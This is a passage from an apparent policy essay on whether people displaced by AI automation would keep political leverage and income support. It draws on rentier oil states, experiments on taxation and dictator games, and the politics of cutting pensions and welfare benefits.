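Oil-rich governments threatened with a takeover also made access to health care and basic education more equal, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 4. Oil-poor governments facing the same threat made no such progress. Eibl and Hertog think these governments had the motive but lacked the money. Rulers may see little point in building schools to win over separatists, who want a different state, but access to basic education did become more equal in oil-rich countries that faced separatists. A second statistical method broadly supported the main result but did not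 confirm the finding about education in countries with separatists.

This is probably the most relevant evidence from oil states for the argument about AI. The governments did not need most citizens' work or taxes, yet they seem to have provided more when citizens posed a greater danger to them. This contradicts the claim that people without economic leverage can expect only charity. It also suggests that they could receive less support if nobody had reason to fear them. In the worked example, cheap automated repression reduced the largest concession that owners would make, and Eibl and Hertog's findings about real governments are some evidence for that prediction.

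The evidence has weak points. The estimate for secondary schools rests on only nine oil-rich countries that faced a takeover. The main results hold for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution, but not for the small and mixed group of religious and right-wing ones. Threats don't arise at random, and poor services may help cause them. Eibl and Hertog could not test whether oil-rich rulers who face no threat treat people worse than rulers without oil. They also found that repression increased after every kind of threat, so people who gained schools may have lost freedom.

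A ruler who wants to buy peace may also have to pay generously. In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) conclude that handing over a large share of oil wealth can prevent violence, while a small share can provoke it. They also find that payments made directly to people prevent conflict better than payments to local governments. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who would depend on a fund like the household's.

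### When the threat has passed

Omanis kept their schools and clinics long after the rebels had lost. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes tend to last once they exist, partly because cuts give opponents a cause. This is a serious problem for the view that support disappears as soon as leverage does. But Oman's rulers never became completely safe. When protests broke out there during the Arab Spring in 2011, Qaboos promised 50,000 public jobs and a monthly payment for people looking for work. Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in spending in the same months.

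In September 2016, after oil prices had fallen, the Saudi government reduced allowances for public employees, who made up about two-thirds of Saudis with jobs. It restored them in April 2017. Officials said the public finances had improved, but people had also complained online and called for protests. In 2020 the government stopped a cost-of-living allowance of 1,000 riyals a month (about $267) and tripled the sales tax to 15%. It did not reverse these measures, and the tax was still 15% five years later. Saudis had no national election in which they could vote against those responsible for either decision.

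Kuwait had an elected parliament that questioned ministers and for years blocked a law that would have let the government borrow more. The state employed most Kuwaitis who had jobs and hardly taxed them, and voting gave them real influence over it. In May 2024 the emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Kuwaitis kept their salaries and subsidies, but lost the parliament that had been their main way of defending them for decades.

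### Norway had democracy first

Norway is the usual example of a country that became rich from oil and stayed accountable. When companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969, Norway had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, with capable officials, working courts, little corruption and a critical press. The state invests its oil income in a fund worth more than $300,000 for each Norwegian.

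A 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti suggests that this order of events matters. They found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. That helps explain why the average effect of oil across all countries can be small or hard to detect. It also means that citizens of today's democracies have a better chance of avoiding such a decline than the Gulf states' experience would suggest, though few countries had institutions as good as Norway's when they found oil.

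However, Norway's government has always depended on its people's work and taxes. Oil has provided roughly 30% of the state's revenue, and most adults work and pay substantial taxes. According to Ross's figures, fuel exports were worth 13% of Norway's national income in 1995, compared with 46% of Kuwait's. Norway's governments also try to spend only about 3% of the fund a year, on average. The fund holds $300,000 per person, so that is $9,000 each, far too little to live on there. Norway therefore shows that a strong democracy can manage a windfall well, but not whether it could do so if its people had no work.

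### How oil differs from AI

Oil runs out, and its price can collapse long before it does, so rulers have reason to prepare for a time when they need their people again. Saudi Arabia's plan to develop other industries by 2030 has come with efforts to bring more women into work. Shortages of money can also reopen political bargaining. Ross cites research on Jordan, which relied partly on foreign aid and money sent home by workers abroad. When both fell in the 1980s, people pressed harder for representation. The argument is stronger for AI, which would not run out in the same way, so owners and governments might never need the public's work again. Competition could reduce AI profits, and owners must keep replacing chips, but a bad year would not make human labour more useful than the machines.

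Oil production also needs some workers, who can have great leverage. In late 1978 striking Iranian oil workers brought exports almost to a halt, and the Shah fled in January 1979. Such strikes can fail, as in Venezuela, where the government outlasted one in 2002–03 and dismissed about 18,000 employees of the state oil company. But the ruler of an oil state still has to worry about strikes, and also needs people to run ministries and police the streets. Oil replaces citizens' taxes, whereas AI could also replace their work in offices, factories and perhaps the army. This difference strengthens the argument most, because people could be left with even less power than they have in oil states.

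The Gulf's workforce also weakens the simple argument that governments treat people well because they need their work. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. They have few political rights, and many live in far worse conditions than the citizens, whose work matters much less. Rulers there support citizens generously because they are citizens. They do so partly because they want citizens' loyalty and fear unrest, and partly because of family ties and ideas about what a ruler owes his own people. A government might likewise keep supporting citizens after AI had taken over their jobs, though it might be less generous to non-citizens.

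An oil exporter sells mainly to foreigners, so it can earn money even when its own people are too poor to buy anything. AI companies also sell abroad, but many of their customers are businesses at home that need buyers. For a while, this would give owners and governments more reason than an oil ruler has to keep household incomes up. That reason would weaken if companies came to trade mostly with one another and with the rich.

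Oil states took over most of the profits from their oil in the 1970s because the companies could not move the oilfields. A government would find it harder to capture AI profits, because AI companies can move much of their business abroad. If it failed to capture them, it might resemble an oil state before nationalisation. Foreign companies kept most of the money in that period, and Andersen and Ross found that oil did no harm to democracy then.

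That comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because governments in those years could still tax other work, while a government facing mass automation might collect little from either workers or owners. If it captured AI profits, it could support everyone but would resemble a rentier state. Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal argued in 2010 that oil does harm only where the government dominates the industry. If the same is true of AI, public ownership would make payments easier to fund but could make the government harder to hold to account.

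Private ownership of AI would bring a different conflict, over taxing the owners. In *Crude Democracy* (2008), the political scientist Thad Dunning argues that oil can sometimes help democracy survive, because a government with oil money does not have to tax the rich, who then have less reason to support a coup. Venezuela's elected governments benefited from this for decades after 1958. Payments funded by a levy on AI profits would have the opposite effect, because they would depend on taxing the rich.

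Most countries have no large AI companies. Their governments might lose income tax revenue as jobs disappeared, while the profits went to companies in the United States or China. A household in one of these countries could have a loyal government, fair elections and a legal right to its payment, and still not have enough money because nobody in the country could make the companies' owners contribute.

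## Experiments on taxes, windfalls and giving without a veto

Oil states differ in so many ways that nobody can be sure how much of their politics comes from oil. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning people or places to treatments at random, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Political scientists have used experiments to study whether people watch a government less closely when it is funded by *windfall revenue*, meaning income that does not come from taxing citizens, such as oil royalties or grants from a higher level of government. Economists have used them to study how much people give to someone who cannot refuse or retaliate. Together, these studies give some idea of whether people living on transfers would still hold the payer to account, and how generous the payer might be if they could not.

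### Paying a tax and watching the government

Laura Paler ran a tax experiment with 1,863 adults from 93 villages in Blora, an Indonesian district with oil and gas, in the three months before a local election in 2010. She reported it in her thesis, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012), and in an article, *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013). Some participants, chosen at random, paid a simulated tax to the district government and heard how much of its budget came from taxes. The others paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls. Paler then surveyed both groups and gave them a chance to send the head of the district a postcard.

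The share of people willing to monitor the budget was five percentage points higher in the tax group, and the share who used the postcard to express dissatisfaction was six points higher. Paying the tax seems to have made people more critical, but the tax group was no more likely to send a postcard at all.

Paler also told some people in both groups how the district had really spent its money. The share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed rose by 44 percentage points, with a similar rise in both groups. The information also affected the windfall group's political actions at least as much as the tax group's. So people who had not paid were less inclined to look for waste, but they minded it just as much when shown it. According to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications, a later team reanalysed Paler's data with her code and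 reproduced seven of the eight claims it checked.

A household whose payment was halved would notice without an audit, but it might need one to find out that the fund's managers were overpaying their friends. Paler's result is less reassuring about that kind of misuse. The tax in her experiment was only simulated, and she compared the tax group with people who had just heard about windfalls, so the gap could mean that taxes make people more watchful or that talk of windfalls makes them less so.

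Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, studied a real property tax in a large Congolese city. The provincial government sent tax collectors to neighbourhoods that Weigel had selected at random from the city's 356. Most residents had never been registered by the state or asked to pay a formal tax. The campaign raised the share who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%. It also raised the share who attended town hall meetings or submitted evaluations of the government by about five percentage points, or 31%, which implies an increase from roughly 16% to 21%. Taking part cost the average resident about a day's household income.

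Even in the taxed neighbourhoods, only about one in nine owners paid the tax, so being asked to pay may have mattered as much as paying. The residents also came to believe that the government had more money, lost less of it and had a greater duty to provide services. Perhaps they went to the meetings because the government now seemed worth talking to. If so, a state that sent every household a monthly payment might produce some of the same effect without taxing anyone.

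### Governments with money from elsewhere

Citizens' attitudes matter less if governments behave the same way whatever the source of their money. In Brazil, federal grants to municipalities jump at certain population thresholds, so a town just above a threshold gets considerably more than an otherwise similar town just below it. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013) used these jumps as a natural experiment, a method called *regression discontinuity*. According to a summary by Alves (2020) in *FPM Constitutional Transfers*, the sample was 1,202 municipalities.

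Brollo and colleagues found that larger grants came with more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. Todesco adds in *More transfers more corruption* that incumbents were more likely to win re-election, even when they stole more. The economists' model explains how this can happen. Suppose voters expect a clinic that costs $1 million and do not know the size of the budget. A mayor with $1.1 million can steal at most $100,000 without disappointing them, while a mayor with $1.5 million can steal $500,000. The chance to steal more also attracts people who go into politics for the money.

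Brollo and colleagues compare large windfalls with smaller ones, so they cannot show that windfalls are worse than taxes. A mayor who collected more tax might also steal more. *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance* (Martínez 2016), a draft of research published in 2023, compares taxes with windfalls in Colombia, where municipalities get some of their money from property tax and some from oil royalties. When officials revalue a municipality's land and buildings, its property tax revenue rises for reasons that have little to do with the mayor's performance. Martínez found that local public services improved after such increases, and that extra royalties did much less for them.

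He suggests that voters may not know about revenue they don't pay themselves, or may not care what happens to it. Paler's results favour the first explanation, since people in her windfall group cared about the money once they knew about it. The Colombian data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Windfalls can also crowd out taxes. Castaneda found that when a reform redistributed royalties among Colombian municipalities, those that gained royalties put less effort into collecting tax. Those that lost royalties put in more, though not enough to make up for the loss. A government that received a large levy from AI companies might likewise stop taxing the people who could still pay, and so escape whatever scrutiny those taxes brought.

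Mayors in Brazil and Colombia have to win elections, and most of their voters have work. The voters therefore still had both electoral and economic leverage, but the source of their local governments' money seems to have affected how well those governments served them.

### Equal demands in Ghana and Uganda

Larger experiments in Africa found no such difference in what citizens demand. De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *On Revenues and Accountability*, interviewed nationally representative samples in Ghana and Uganda. They told each person that the government expected to receive 2.1 billion cedis in Ghana or 5 trillion shillings in Uganda, and randomly varied whether the money would come from taxes, oil or foreign aid. They then invited people to sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, to text their member of parliament, and to donate part of their interview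 payment to a watchdog group.

About 61% of the Ghanaians and 58% of the Ugandans signed the petition, according to the *Erratum* (2019) to the published article, which corrected a data error without changing the conclusions. But they were no more likely to act over tax money than over oil or aid money. The samples of 3,566 and 3,186 should have been large enough to show any important difference. About 500 current and former members of parliament also saw little difference between the three sources. Citizens were more optimistic when charities rather than the government would manage the money, so they seemed to care more about who held it than about where it came from.

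The most obvious reason for the disagreement with Paler is that nobody in this experiment paid anything. The interviewers told people about taxes they would pay in future, while Paler's tax group handed over a simulated payment. People generally dislike losing money more than they like gaining the same amount (*loss aversion*), and hearing about a tax may not produce that feeling. In laboratory experiments in Uganda in which people did pay, Martin found that taxation made them 12% more willing to punish a leader, and 30% more willing in the group with the most experience of paying tax.

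Another reason is that most Ghanaians and Ugandans pay tax mainly through the prices of what they buy, and may hardly notice it. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) tested this in Kampala, in 72 sessions of 16 people. In each round of the tax version, a player called the Citizen earned 1,500 shillings, well under a dollar, spent 500 on something like soap or rice, and paid 500 in tax. The researchers doubled the tax and gave the 1,000 shillings to another player, the Leader, who decided how much to pass on to the Citizen. In the windfall version, the Citizen earned 1,000 shillings and paid no tax, and the Leader's 1,000 came from outside. Both versions left the Citizen with 500 shillings and the Leader with 1,000.

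The Citizen could pay 100 shillings to fine the Leader 400, and stated in advance the smallest share they would accept without imposing a fine. Citizens demanded the least when the Leader's fund was a windfall. They demanded more when the price of the soap included a tax that nobody mentioned again, and about 27 shillings more than that when they saw the tax leave the shop and reach the Leader. A visible sales tax had about the same effect as a direct tax. The differences were reliable but small, since 27 shillings is less than 3% of the Leader's fund.

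The household's remaining taxes therefore seem unlikely to prompt much scrutiny of the government. The household pays sales tax, which people tend to stop noticing, with money from the fund. Few people in that position would think of themselves as paying for the government.

But taxation may not be the only way to make people feel that public money is theirs. De la Cuesta and Milner's team suggest that Ghanaians and Ugandans already felt they owned the oil and aid money, which would explain why they guarded it as closely as taxes. Related experiments in *Owning It* (2022) found that people who felt more ownership of public revenue put more pressure on leaders, and that simple interventions could raise this feeling about oil and aid until demands matched those for taxes. Alvarado et al. (2024) draw the same conclusion and tested it further in villages in Peru. If that is right, people could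 watch a fund closely because they regarded it as their own, even if nobody paid into it.

The tax experiments give only modest support to the idea that untaxed people become passive. They also concern people's willingness to punish a government, while the argument about AI concerns their ability to do so. In the Kampala game, the researchers gave every Citizen the power to fine the Leader, who lost four times what the Citizen paid to impose the fine. The household with the halved payment would surely be angry enough to use such a power, but it may not have one.

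### Offers that people can and cannot refuse

Economists use two simple games to study what happens when people lose the power to refuse. In the *ultimatum game*, a researcher gives one player, the proposer, some money, such as $10, and asks how much of it to offer a second player. If the second player accepts, they divide the money that way, but if the second player refuses, both get nothing. The *dictator game* is the same except that the second player has to take whatever the proposer gives.

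Across many experiments with the ultimatum game, people have turned down offers of less than a fifth of the money about half the time. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer, since even $1 is better than nothing. Like a strike, a refusal loses money for the person who refuses, but the risk of it gives the proposer a selfish motive to be fair. The table illustrates this motive with invented chances of acceptance.

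| Offer out of $10 | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps if accepted | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 20% | $9 | $1.80 |
| $2 | 50% | $8 | $4.00 |
| $4 | 95% | $6 | $5.70 |
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5.00 |

Even a selfish proposer would offer $4 here, so generous offers in the ultimatum game tell us little about kindness. In *Fairness in Simple Bargaining Experiments*, Robert Forsythe and colleagues (1994) separated the wish to be fair from the fear of rejection. They assigned students to either the ultimatum game or the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot reject the offer, with $5 or $10 at stake. If proposers were generous only because they wanted to be fair, they should have given the same amount in both games.

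In the ultimatum game most offers were at or near half, while in the dictator game the average gift was a little under a quarter of the money. With $10 at stake, about a fifth of the dictators kept everything and about a fifth gave half. Taking away the veto cut the average by about half, but many people still gave when the other player could not reject the offer. Some of the groups had only a couple of dozen pairs, but other researchers have found the same pattern many times. Forsythe and colleagues also found that dictators were more generous when the money was imaginary, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much they would share.

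*Dictator Games: A Meta Study* (Christoph Engel, 2011) combined the results of 616 versions of the dictator game from over a hundred papers. On average, dictators gave away about 28% of the money. Around 36% of dictators gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. They gave more when the recipient seemed to deserve it.

Many ordinary people in laboratories give something to people who cannot threaten them. The formal models of rulers and owners predict that people without a threat will get nothing, because they assume that the powerful care only about themselves. But the amount people give varies widely, which would matter to anyone who depended on a single owner. If owners behaved like Engel's dictators, someone who relied on one of them would have a 36% chance of getting nothing. With five owners who decided independently, the chance that all five gave nothing would be 0.36^5, or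 about 0.6%. Several owners are therefore safer than one, provided that they do not copy one another or drive the generous ones out of business.

### Earned money and the option to take

In a standard dictator game, the researchers give the dictator the money. Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren (2002) tested in *Hardnose the Dictator* how dictators behave when they have earned it. Their participants answered questions from a business school entrance test and received $10 or $40 depending on their score. Between 70% and 80% of dictators who had earned the money kept all of it, compared with fewer than one in five of those who had been given it. When dictators had earned the money and nobody, including the researchers, could tell who had given what, at least 95% kept everything.

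This is probably the most worrying result for the household, because people who build AI companies are likely to feel they earned the profits. Other people could reasonably reply that the profits also depend on public research, on everybody's writing and on luck. Whether the owners accepted that reply might affect how much they gave.

In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, John List (2007) gave both players $5 and gave the dictator another $5 to divide. About 70% of dictators gave something. In a second version, they could also take $1 from the other player, and the share who gave fell to about a third. When they could take all $5, only about one in ten gave anything, and most dictators took money. Nicholas Bardsley (2008) found a similar fall in giving in *Dictator Game Giving*. He suspects that much of the usual generosity is an artefact of the experiment, because people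 think they are expected to give when giving is the only possible action.

In *Give and Take in Dictator Games* (2013), Alexander Cappelen and colleagues repeated the test with adults from the general population of Denmark. They made clear which money belonged to whom, in case List's dictators had been unsure. The option to take still reduced giving. They think people partly want to show that they are not entirely selfish, and that a person who could have taken $5 can show this by taking nothing.

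That explanation matters because owners of AI could take as well as give, for example by lobbying for a lower levy, moving profits abroad or raising prices. An owner who did none of these things might feel generous even though the household's payment had not changed. However, List also ran a version in which both players had worked for their money, and about two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took. People seem to respect earnings, including other people's. That norm would protect a household living on transfers less than a household with savings from its own work.

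Some giving also depends on the recipient knowing that there was a choice. Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes (2006) let dictators choose between playing a $10 game and leaving with $9 without the recipient ever learning about the game. Eleven of the 40 dictators took the $9, even though a selfish player could have kept the full $10 and a generous one could have shared it. They seem to have been paying $1 to escape a situation in which they would have given only to avoid disappointing someone. Owners could escape it more easily, for instance by leaving decisions about the payment to a committee or to the software that runs the fund.

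### Larger stakes and richer givers

Most of these experiments involve sums that people might spend on lunch. *Stake Size Effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game Offers*, a 2019 paper by Andrea Larney, Amanda Rotella and Pat Barclay, combined studies that had varied the amount of money at stake. Larger sums made dictators give a slightly smaller share and had almost no effect on offers in the ultimatum game. But few of those studies used sums large enough to change a participant's life.

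Steffen Andersen and colleagues (2011) used much larger amounts in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*. They ran the experiment in poor villages in north-east India, where the largest sum, 20,000 rupees, was worth about 1,600 hours of work. They worded the instructions to encourage low offers. People often refused a small share when little was at stake, but almost nobody did when the sum was 20,000 rupees.

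The villagers had the same formal power to refuse in both cases, but they could not afford to use it when a tenth of 20,000 rupees was more than they could earn in several weeks. People may therefore keep a formal veto that they can no longer use in practice. A household with no savings and no other income would find it hard to turn down $2,000 a month in protest at losing the other $2,000.

Two studies are more encouraging about givers. In *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?*, Ryan Dwyer and colleagues (2023) followed 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 from two wealthy donors. On average, they spent more than $6,400 of it to benefit others, including almost $1,700 on donations to charity. Those who had to post their spending on Twitter were no more generous than those asked to keep it private. However, the recipients had not earned the money, and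 they knew that researchers would see how they spent it. Much of what they spent on others also went to family and friends, whereas a household dependent on the owners of AI would have no such tie to them.

In *Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (2015), Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy studied givers who more closely resemble the owners of AI. They recruited clients of a Dutch bank who had at least €1 million and gave them €100 to divide with a person on a low income. When the recipient could not refuse the offer, the millionaires gave away about 70% on average, far more than people usually do. They gave slightly less when the recipient could refuse, whereas people usually give more. Smeets and colleagues suggest that the power to refuse turned an act of charity into a negotiation.

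This is good evidence that wealth does not make people mean, and it shows that the veto does not always raise the offer. It is weak evidence about how people would share a fortune, because a person with €1 million gives up almost nothing by parting with €70 and might feel differently about 70% of their income. The millionaires were also more generous to the poor than to other millionaires, so they might have felt less sympathy for people who lived comfortably on a large payment.

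### How little one decision about ten dollars can show

Players in these games are nearly always strangers who will never meet again, which could make them either more or less generous than real owners. Anonymity removes gratitude, friendship and reputation, all of which might lead an owner to keep paying. But it also removes conflict, since the recipient in a dictator game has not voted for higher taxes, sued the dictator or protested outside the dictator's office. An owner who had faced these things for years might give much less than 28%.

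A single decision is also weak evidence of whether generosity lasts. In *Selfish in the End?* (2007), Jeannette Brosig and colleagues had the same people play a set of dictator games and other simple games on several occasions. Many made generous choices the first time. By the last round, a theory that assumed pure selfishness predicted their behaviour best, and only the people who had been selfish from the start behaved consistently. Somebody would have to decide on the household's payment every year for decades. Unlike these players, real donors can commit themselves by setting up a foundation or signing a contract, so their generosity need not decline in the same way.

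The games also leave out competition and chains of command. A dictator in a laboratory game answers to nobody and loses only the money given away. The head of an AI company has shareholders, rivals and perhaps a government to satisfy, and can't spend money on chips after giving it to strangers. A generous person in that job might give a smaller share than they would at home, but they might still give far more in total, since even a small share of a very large income is a lot of money.

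## How people who do not work have kept or lost public support

Rich democracies already pay benefits to millions of people who produce little for the market, including pensioners, children and many disabled people. These groups could not stop production by staying at home, yet governments support them, and politicians are especially wary of offending pensioners. This is the most obvious objection to the claim that people without economic leverage must rely on goodwill. Whether similar support would help the household with the halved payment depends on what protects these groups now, and on whether that protection would last if most of the people who pay for it stopped working.

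### How a pension created its own defenders

In the 1950s Social Security, the US public pension, paid modest benefits to only some older Americans, and older people took less part in politics than younger people did. Older Americans now vote and give money to campaigns more than any other age group. The political scientist Andrea Louise Campbell argues in *The Reciprocal Participation-Policy Relationship*, the first chapter of her 2003 book *How Policies Make Citizens*, that the programme caused part of this change. It gave older people an income and, by letting them retire, free time. It also made their standard of living depend on government decisions, and gave parties and lobby groups a shared interest to organise them around. When politicians threatened the programme, older people became more active, and lawmakers took notice.

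The people who most depend on Social Security seem the most willing to defend it. In 1992 the poorest 40% of older Americans got more than 80% of their income from the programme, while the richest fifth got 18%. Poor Americans usually participate less in politics than rich ones, but Campbell (2002), in *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, found that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to have complained to an official about Social Security. Only 235 older people answered these survey questions, and some of the complaints may have been about a missing cheque rather than policy.

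These findings are almost the opposite of what the argument about AI implies, because dependence on a payment seems to have given people political power. Campbell describes a different pattern among people on welfare (cash aid for the poor). Their caseworkers ask personal questions and appear to have a lot of discretion over who gets what. Many claimants conclude that the government will not listen to them, and they take part in politics even less than their poverty would predict. The household might therefore be more likely to defend its payment if a fund paid it automatically than if the fund's officials could question how it lived.

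The size of the payment may matter too. *The Electoral Effects of Old-Age Assistance and the Social Security Act* examines a 1930s programme that gave money to destitute older Americans, with an application process that was deliberately unpleasant. In counties with many older residents, turnout rose by about 0.9 percentage points when states paid each recipient an extra $84 a year, but it did not rise when states extended the payments to more people. The full study, *Electoral Effects of Social Policy*, adds that the programme lost President Roosevelt votes in Republican areas, because some of the people it drew into voting were Republicans.

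A newer study, *When habit prevails* (2026), followed 93,000 public employees in Illinois through twelve elections, after a reform that raised some retired employees' pensions by 36%. The increase did not change turnout, even among those with low incomes. Most older people vote out of habit, so more money may make little difference to whether they vote. The result weakens the idea that generous benefits make people more likely to vote, but the study did not test how people react when a government takes benefits away.

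### Why governments prefer cuts that nobody notices

Paul Pierson's 1994 book *Dismantling the Welfare State?* is the classic account of why benefit cuts are difficult. Suppose a government takes £300 a year from each of 10 million pensioners to cut taxes by £100 a year for each of 30 million workers. The pensioners are more likely to notice and to have organisations that complain for them, and loss aversion makes them angrier. A government that wants to cut benefits therefore puts much of its effort into avoiding blame.

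Pierson (1996), in *The New Politics of the Welfare State*, tested this account on four countries. Britain is the most relevant case here because its workers lost a good deal of economic leverage. The share of workers in trade unions fell from over 55% in 1979 to 35% in 1993. The Conservatives won four elections in a row, and a British government with a majority faces few obstacles. Yet spending on benefits, health, education and housing hardly changed, going from 26.1% of national income in 1979 to 25.6% in 1990. Pierson concludes that the welfare state had come to depend less on the unions that helped to build it, because millions of recipients would now defend it themselves.

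This is some of the best evidence that votes can protect support when economic leverage declines, but it has two weaknesses. Higher unemployment can keep spending up even while a government makes each benefit less generous, and most British voters still had jobs.

The cuts that did succeed were mostly hard to see. From 1980 the government raised the basic state pension only in line with prices; before that, the pension had kept up with wages as well. Nobody's pension fell, but over the next three decades the basic pension dropped from about a quarter of average earnings to about a sixth. Since 2011 governments have usually raised it by whichever is highest of wage growth, inflation and 2.5%, and no party has wanted to tell pensioners that these increases will end.

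Linking a payment to prices would protect people even less in a fast-growing AI economy. If national income grew by 10% a year after inflation, a household's price-linked payment would fall to 39% of its original share of national income after ten years. The household could still buy as much as before, except where it had to compete with the owners of AI for something scarce, such as land.

### A pension that Congress can change

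Older Americans' political strength matters because their legal right to Social Security is weaker than many of them probably assume. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960). Ephram Nestor, a Bulgarian immigrant, paid Social Security taxes from 1936 until he retired in 1955. A year later the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s and, under a 1954 law, stopped his pension, which the Cato Institute puts at $55.60 a month.

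Nestor argued that he had a right to the pension because he had paid for it. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, five votes to four. It held that a worker in Social Security is unlike someone who has bought an annuity, because no contract promises the benefit and its size does not depend on how much tax the worker paid. It also reasoned that Congress could not adjust the programme as conditions changed if benefits were "accrued property rights". The Court has since repeated that workers have no such right.

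Social Security benefits are legally enforceable only as long as the law that provides them stays the same. Congress cannot cut benefits for a wholly arbitrary reason, and officials must follow a fair procedure before they stop a person's payments. But if Congress passed a law that halved every Social Security pension, recipients would probably lose in court.

American voters have kept Social Security largely intact. *The Political Economy of Social Security Reform* estimates that 40% of them will pay more into the programme over their lives than they get out, but that fewer than 10% would pay in more than they get out from now on if it continued unchanged. Most people have already paid much of what they owe and want to collect their benefits.

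That support may soon be tested more severely. The programme's trustees said in 2025 that its pension reserves would run out in 2033, and that its income would then cover only 77% of benefits. Until now, recipients have been safe when Congress did nothing, but if it does not act before the reserves run out, their benefits will be cut by almost a quarter.

### American families who lost their entitlement

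When Pierson wrote in early 1996, the Republicans had just won control of Congress, and he doubted that Americans would tolerate sharp cuts. He was right about pensions, which the Republicans had already promised to leave alone, but wrong about cash welfare. In August 1996 President Clinton signed a law that abolished Aid to Families with Dependent Children, the main cash benefit for poor families.

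Until 1996, US states had to pay every family that qualified for Aid to Families with Dependent Children. Congress replaced it that year with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, which does not guarantee aid to anyone. The new programme limits federally funded aid to five years for most families and requires many parents to work or look for work. Congress gives the states a fixed sum of about $16.5 billion a year, and they may spend much of it on things other than cash aid. The sum has not risen with inflation, so in 2026 it buys about half as much as it did in 1996.

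More than 12 million people received cash welfare in 1996, compared with about two million in recent years. This fall exaggerates the harm, because some former recipients found jobs in the strong economy of the late 1990s and larger tax credits helped many working parents. But the programme also helped only 21 of every 100 poor families with children in 2020, down from 68 in 1996.

The real value of welfare payments had been falling for decades before the law changed. States set the amounts, and most did not raise them as prices rose. Pierson notes that families lost more this way under Jimmy Carter, when inflation was high, than under Ronald Reagan, who campaigned against welfare.

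A larger group of parents also lost a benefit with little resistance. For six months in 2021, the US government paid most families $250 or $300 a month for each child. Child poverty, counted after taxes and benefits, fell to 5.2% that year. Congress then let the payments lapse, and the rate rose to 12.4% in 2022. Tens of millions of parents could vote, but six months was probably too short for them to start relying on the money or to form organisations to defend it. People may therefore be best able to protect a payment they have had for years.

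### Why Alaska's veto lasted

Governor Walker's 2016 veto cutting Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend stood, although Campbell's reasoning implies that the dividend should be easy to defend. Nearly every resident receives it, no caseworker asks them questions, and they can see at once if it shrinks. Overriding such a veto takes three-quarters of the legislature's 60 members, so Walker needed only 16 of them on his side.

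When the Alaska Supreme Court upheld the veto in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*, it explained that the delegates who wrote the state's constitution in the 1950s thought permanently setting money aside for one purpose was "a fiscal evil", because elected politicians ought to decide each year what the state needs most. This democratic argument has some force, since a dividend that nobody could cut would have to be paid even if schools were closing for lack of money.

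However, the same rules make it easier to lower the dividend than to raise it. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising to reverse the cut by paying the full amount under the formula in state law, but he did not have the power to do it alone. In 2019 he approved a dividend of $1,600 and said he wanted to pay about $1,400 more, but that only the legislature could add the money (Alaska Public Media, *Governor signs $1,600 PFD*, 2019). In 2021 he proposed $2,350, but legislative negotiators agreed on $1,100 (Alaska Public Media, 2021).

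High oil prices brought a payment of $3,284 in 2022, but the dividend was $1,000 in 2025. Alaska Public Media (2025) reported that its size was no longer contentious among budget negotiators, as it had been in earlier years. Residents received $1,000 again in 2026, plus the $200 for energy. In ten years a shocking cut had become almost normal, much as Ova's model of fading expectations would predict. But Alaskans have reasons to accept the cut that the household would not have. They also want good schools, they pay no state income tax, and most have wages to live on.

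### Iran's unchanging payment

In December 2010 Iran's government sharply raised the prices of fuel and bread, which it had kept very low. To compensate, it paid almost everyone in the country 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. These payments came to more than a quarter of the median household's income.

The government soon found the payments too expensive but never dared to abolish them. In 2014 it asked better-off families to give them up, but about 73 million people, the great majority of the population, signed up to keep them. It then left the amount unchanged while inflation reduced its value, so no official had to announce a cut. By early 2022 the payment had lost about nine-tenths of its value and was worth less than $2 at the market exchange rate.

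When the government ended a subsidy for imported food in 2022, it raised the payment to between three and four million rials for most people. In January 2026, during nationwide protests over the cost of living, it offered most Iranians a further 10 million rials a month in shopping credit, worth about $7. Security forces killed thousands of protesters that month. The government used both money and force, as Oman's had in the 1970s.

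Elections gave Iranians little power to protect the payment, because an unelected council decides who may stand. Even so, the government was reluctant to withdraw it openly. Inflation was a safer way to reduce its value, because people noticed the loss only gradually and could blame it on sanctions, traders or the central bank.

### Two British retreats in 2025

Elections had much more effect in Britain. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would stop the winter fuel payment, worth £200 or £300 a year, for pensioners in England and Wales who did not receive means-tested benefits. The cut reduced recipients from about 11 million to about 1.5 million and was expected to save around £1.5 billion a year. Labour did badly in local elections in May 2025, and many of its politicians blamed the cut. In June the government restored the payment for every pensioner with an income of up to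 £35,000, or about nine million people. That limit still applies in 2026, and the tax office is recovering the money from pensioners above it.

Yet pensioners have never forced a government to reverse the larger loss caused by inflation. The payment was £200 for most households in 2000 and still is, apart from temporary additions in some years. Prices have risen by about 90% since then, so the payment has lost nearly half its value for everyone who gets it.

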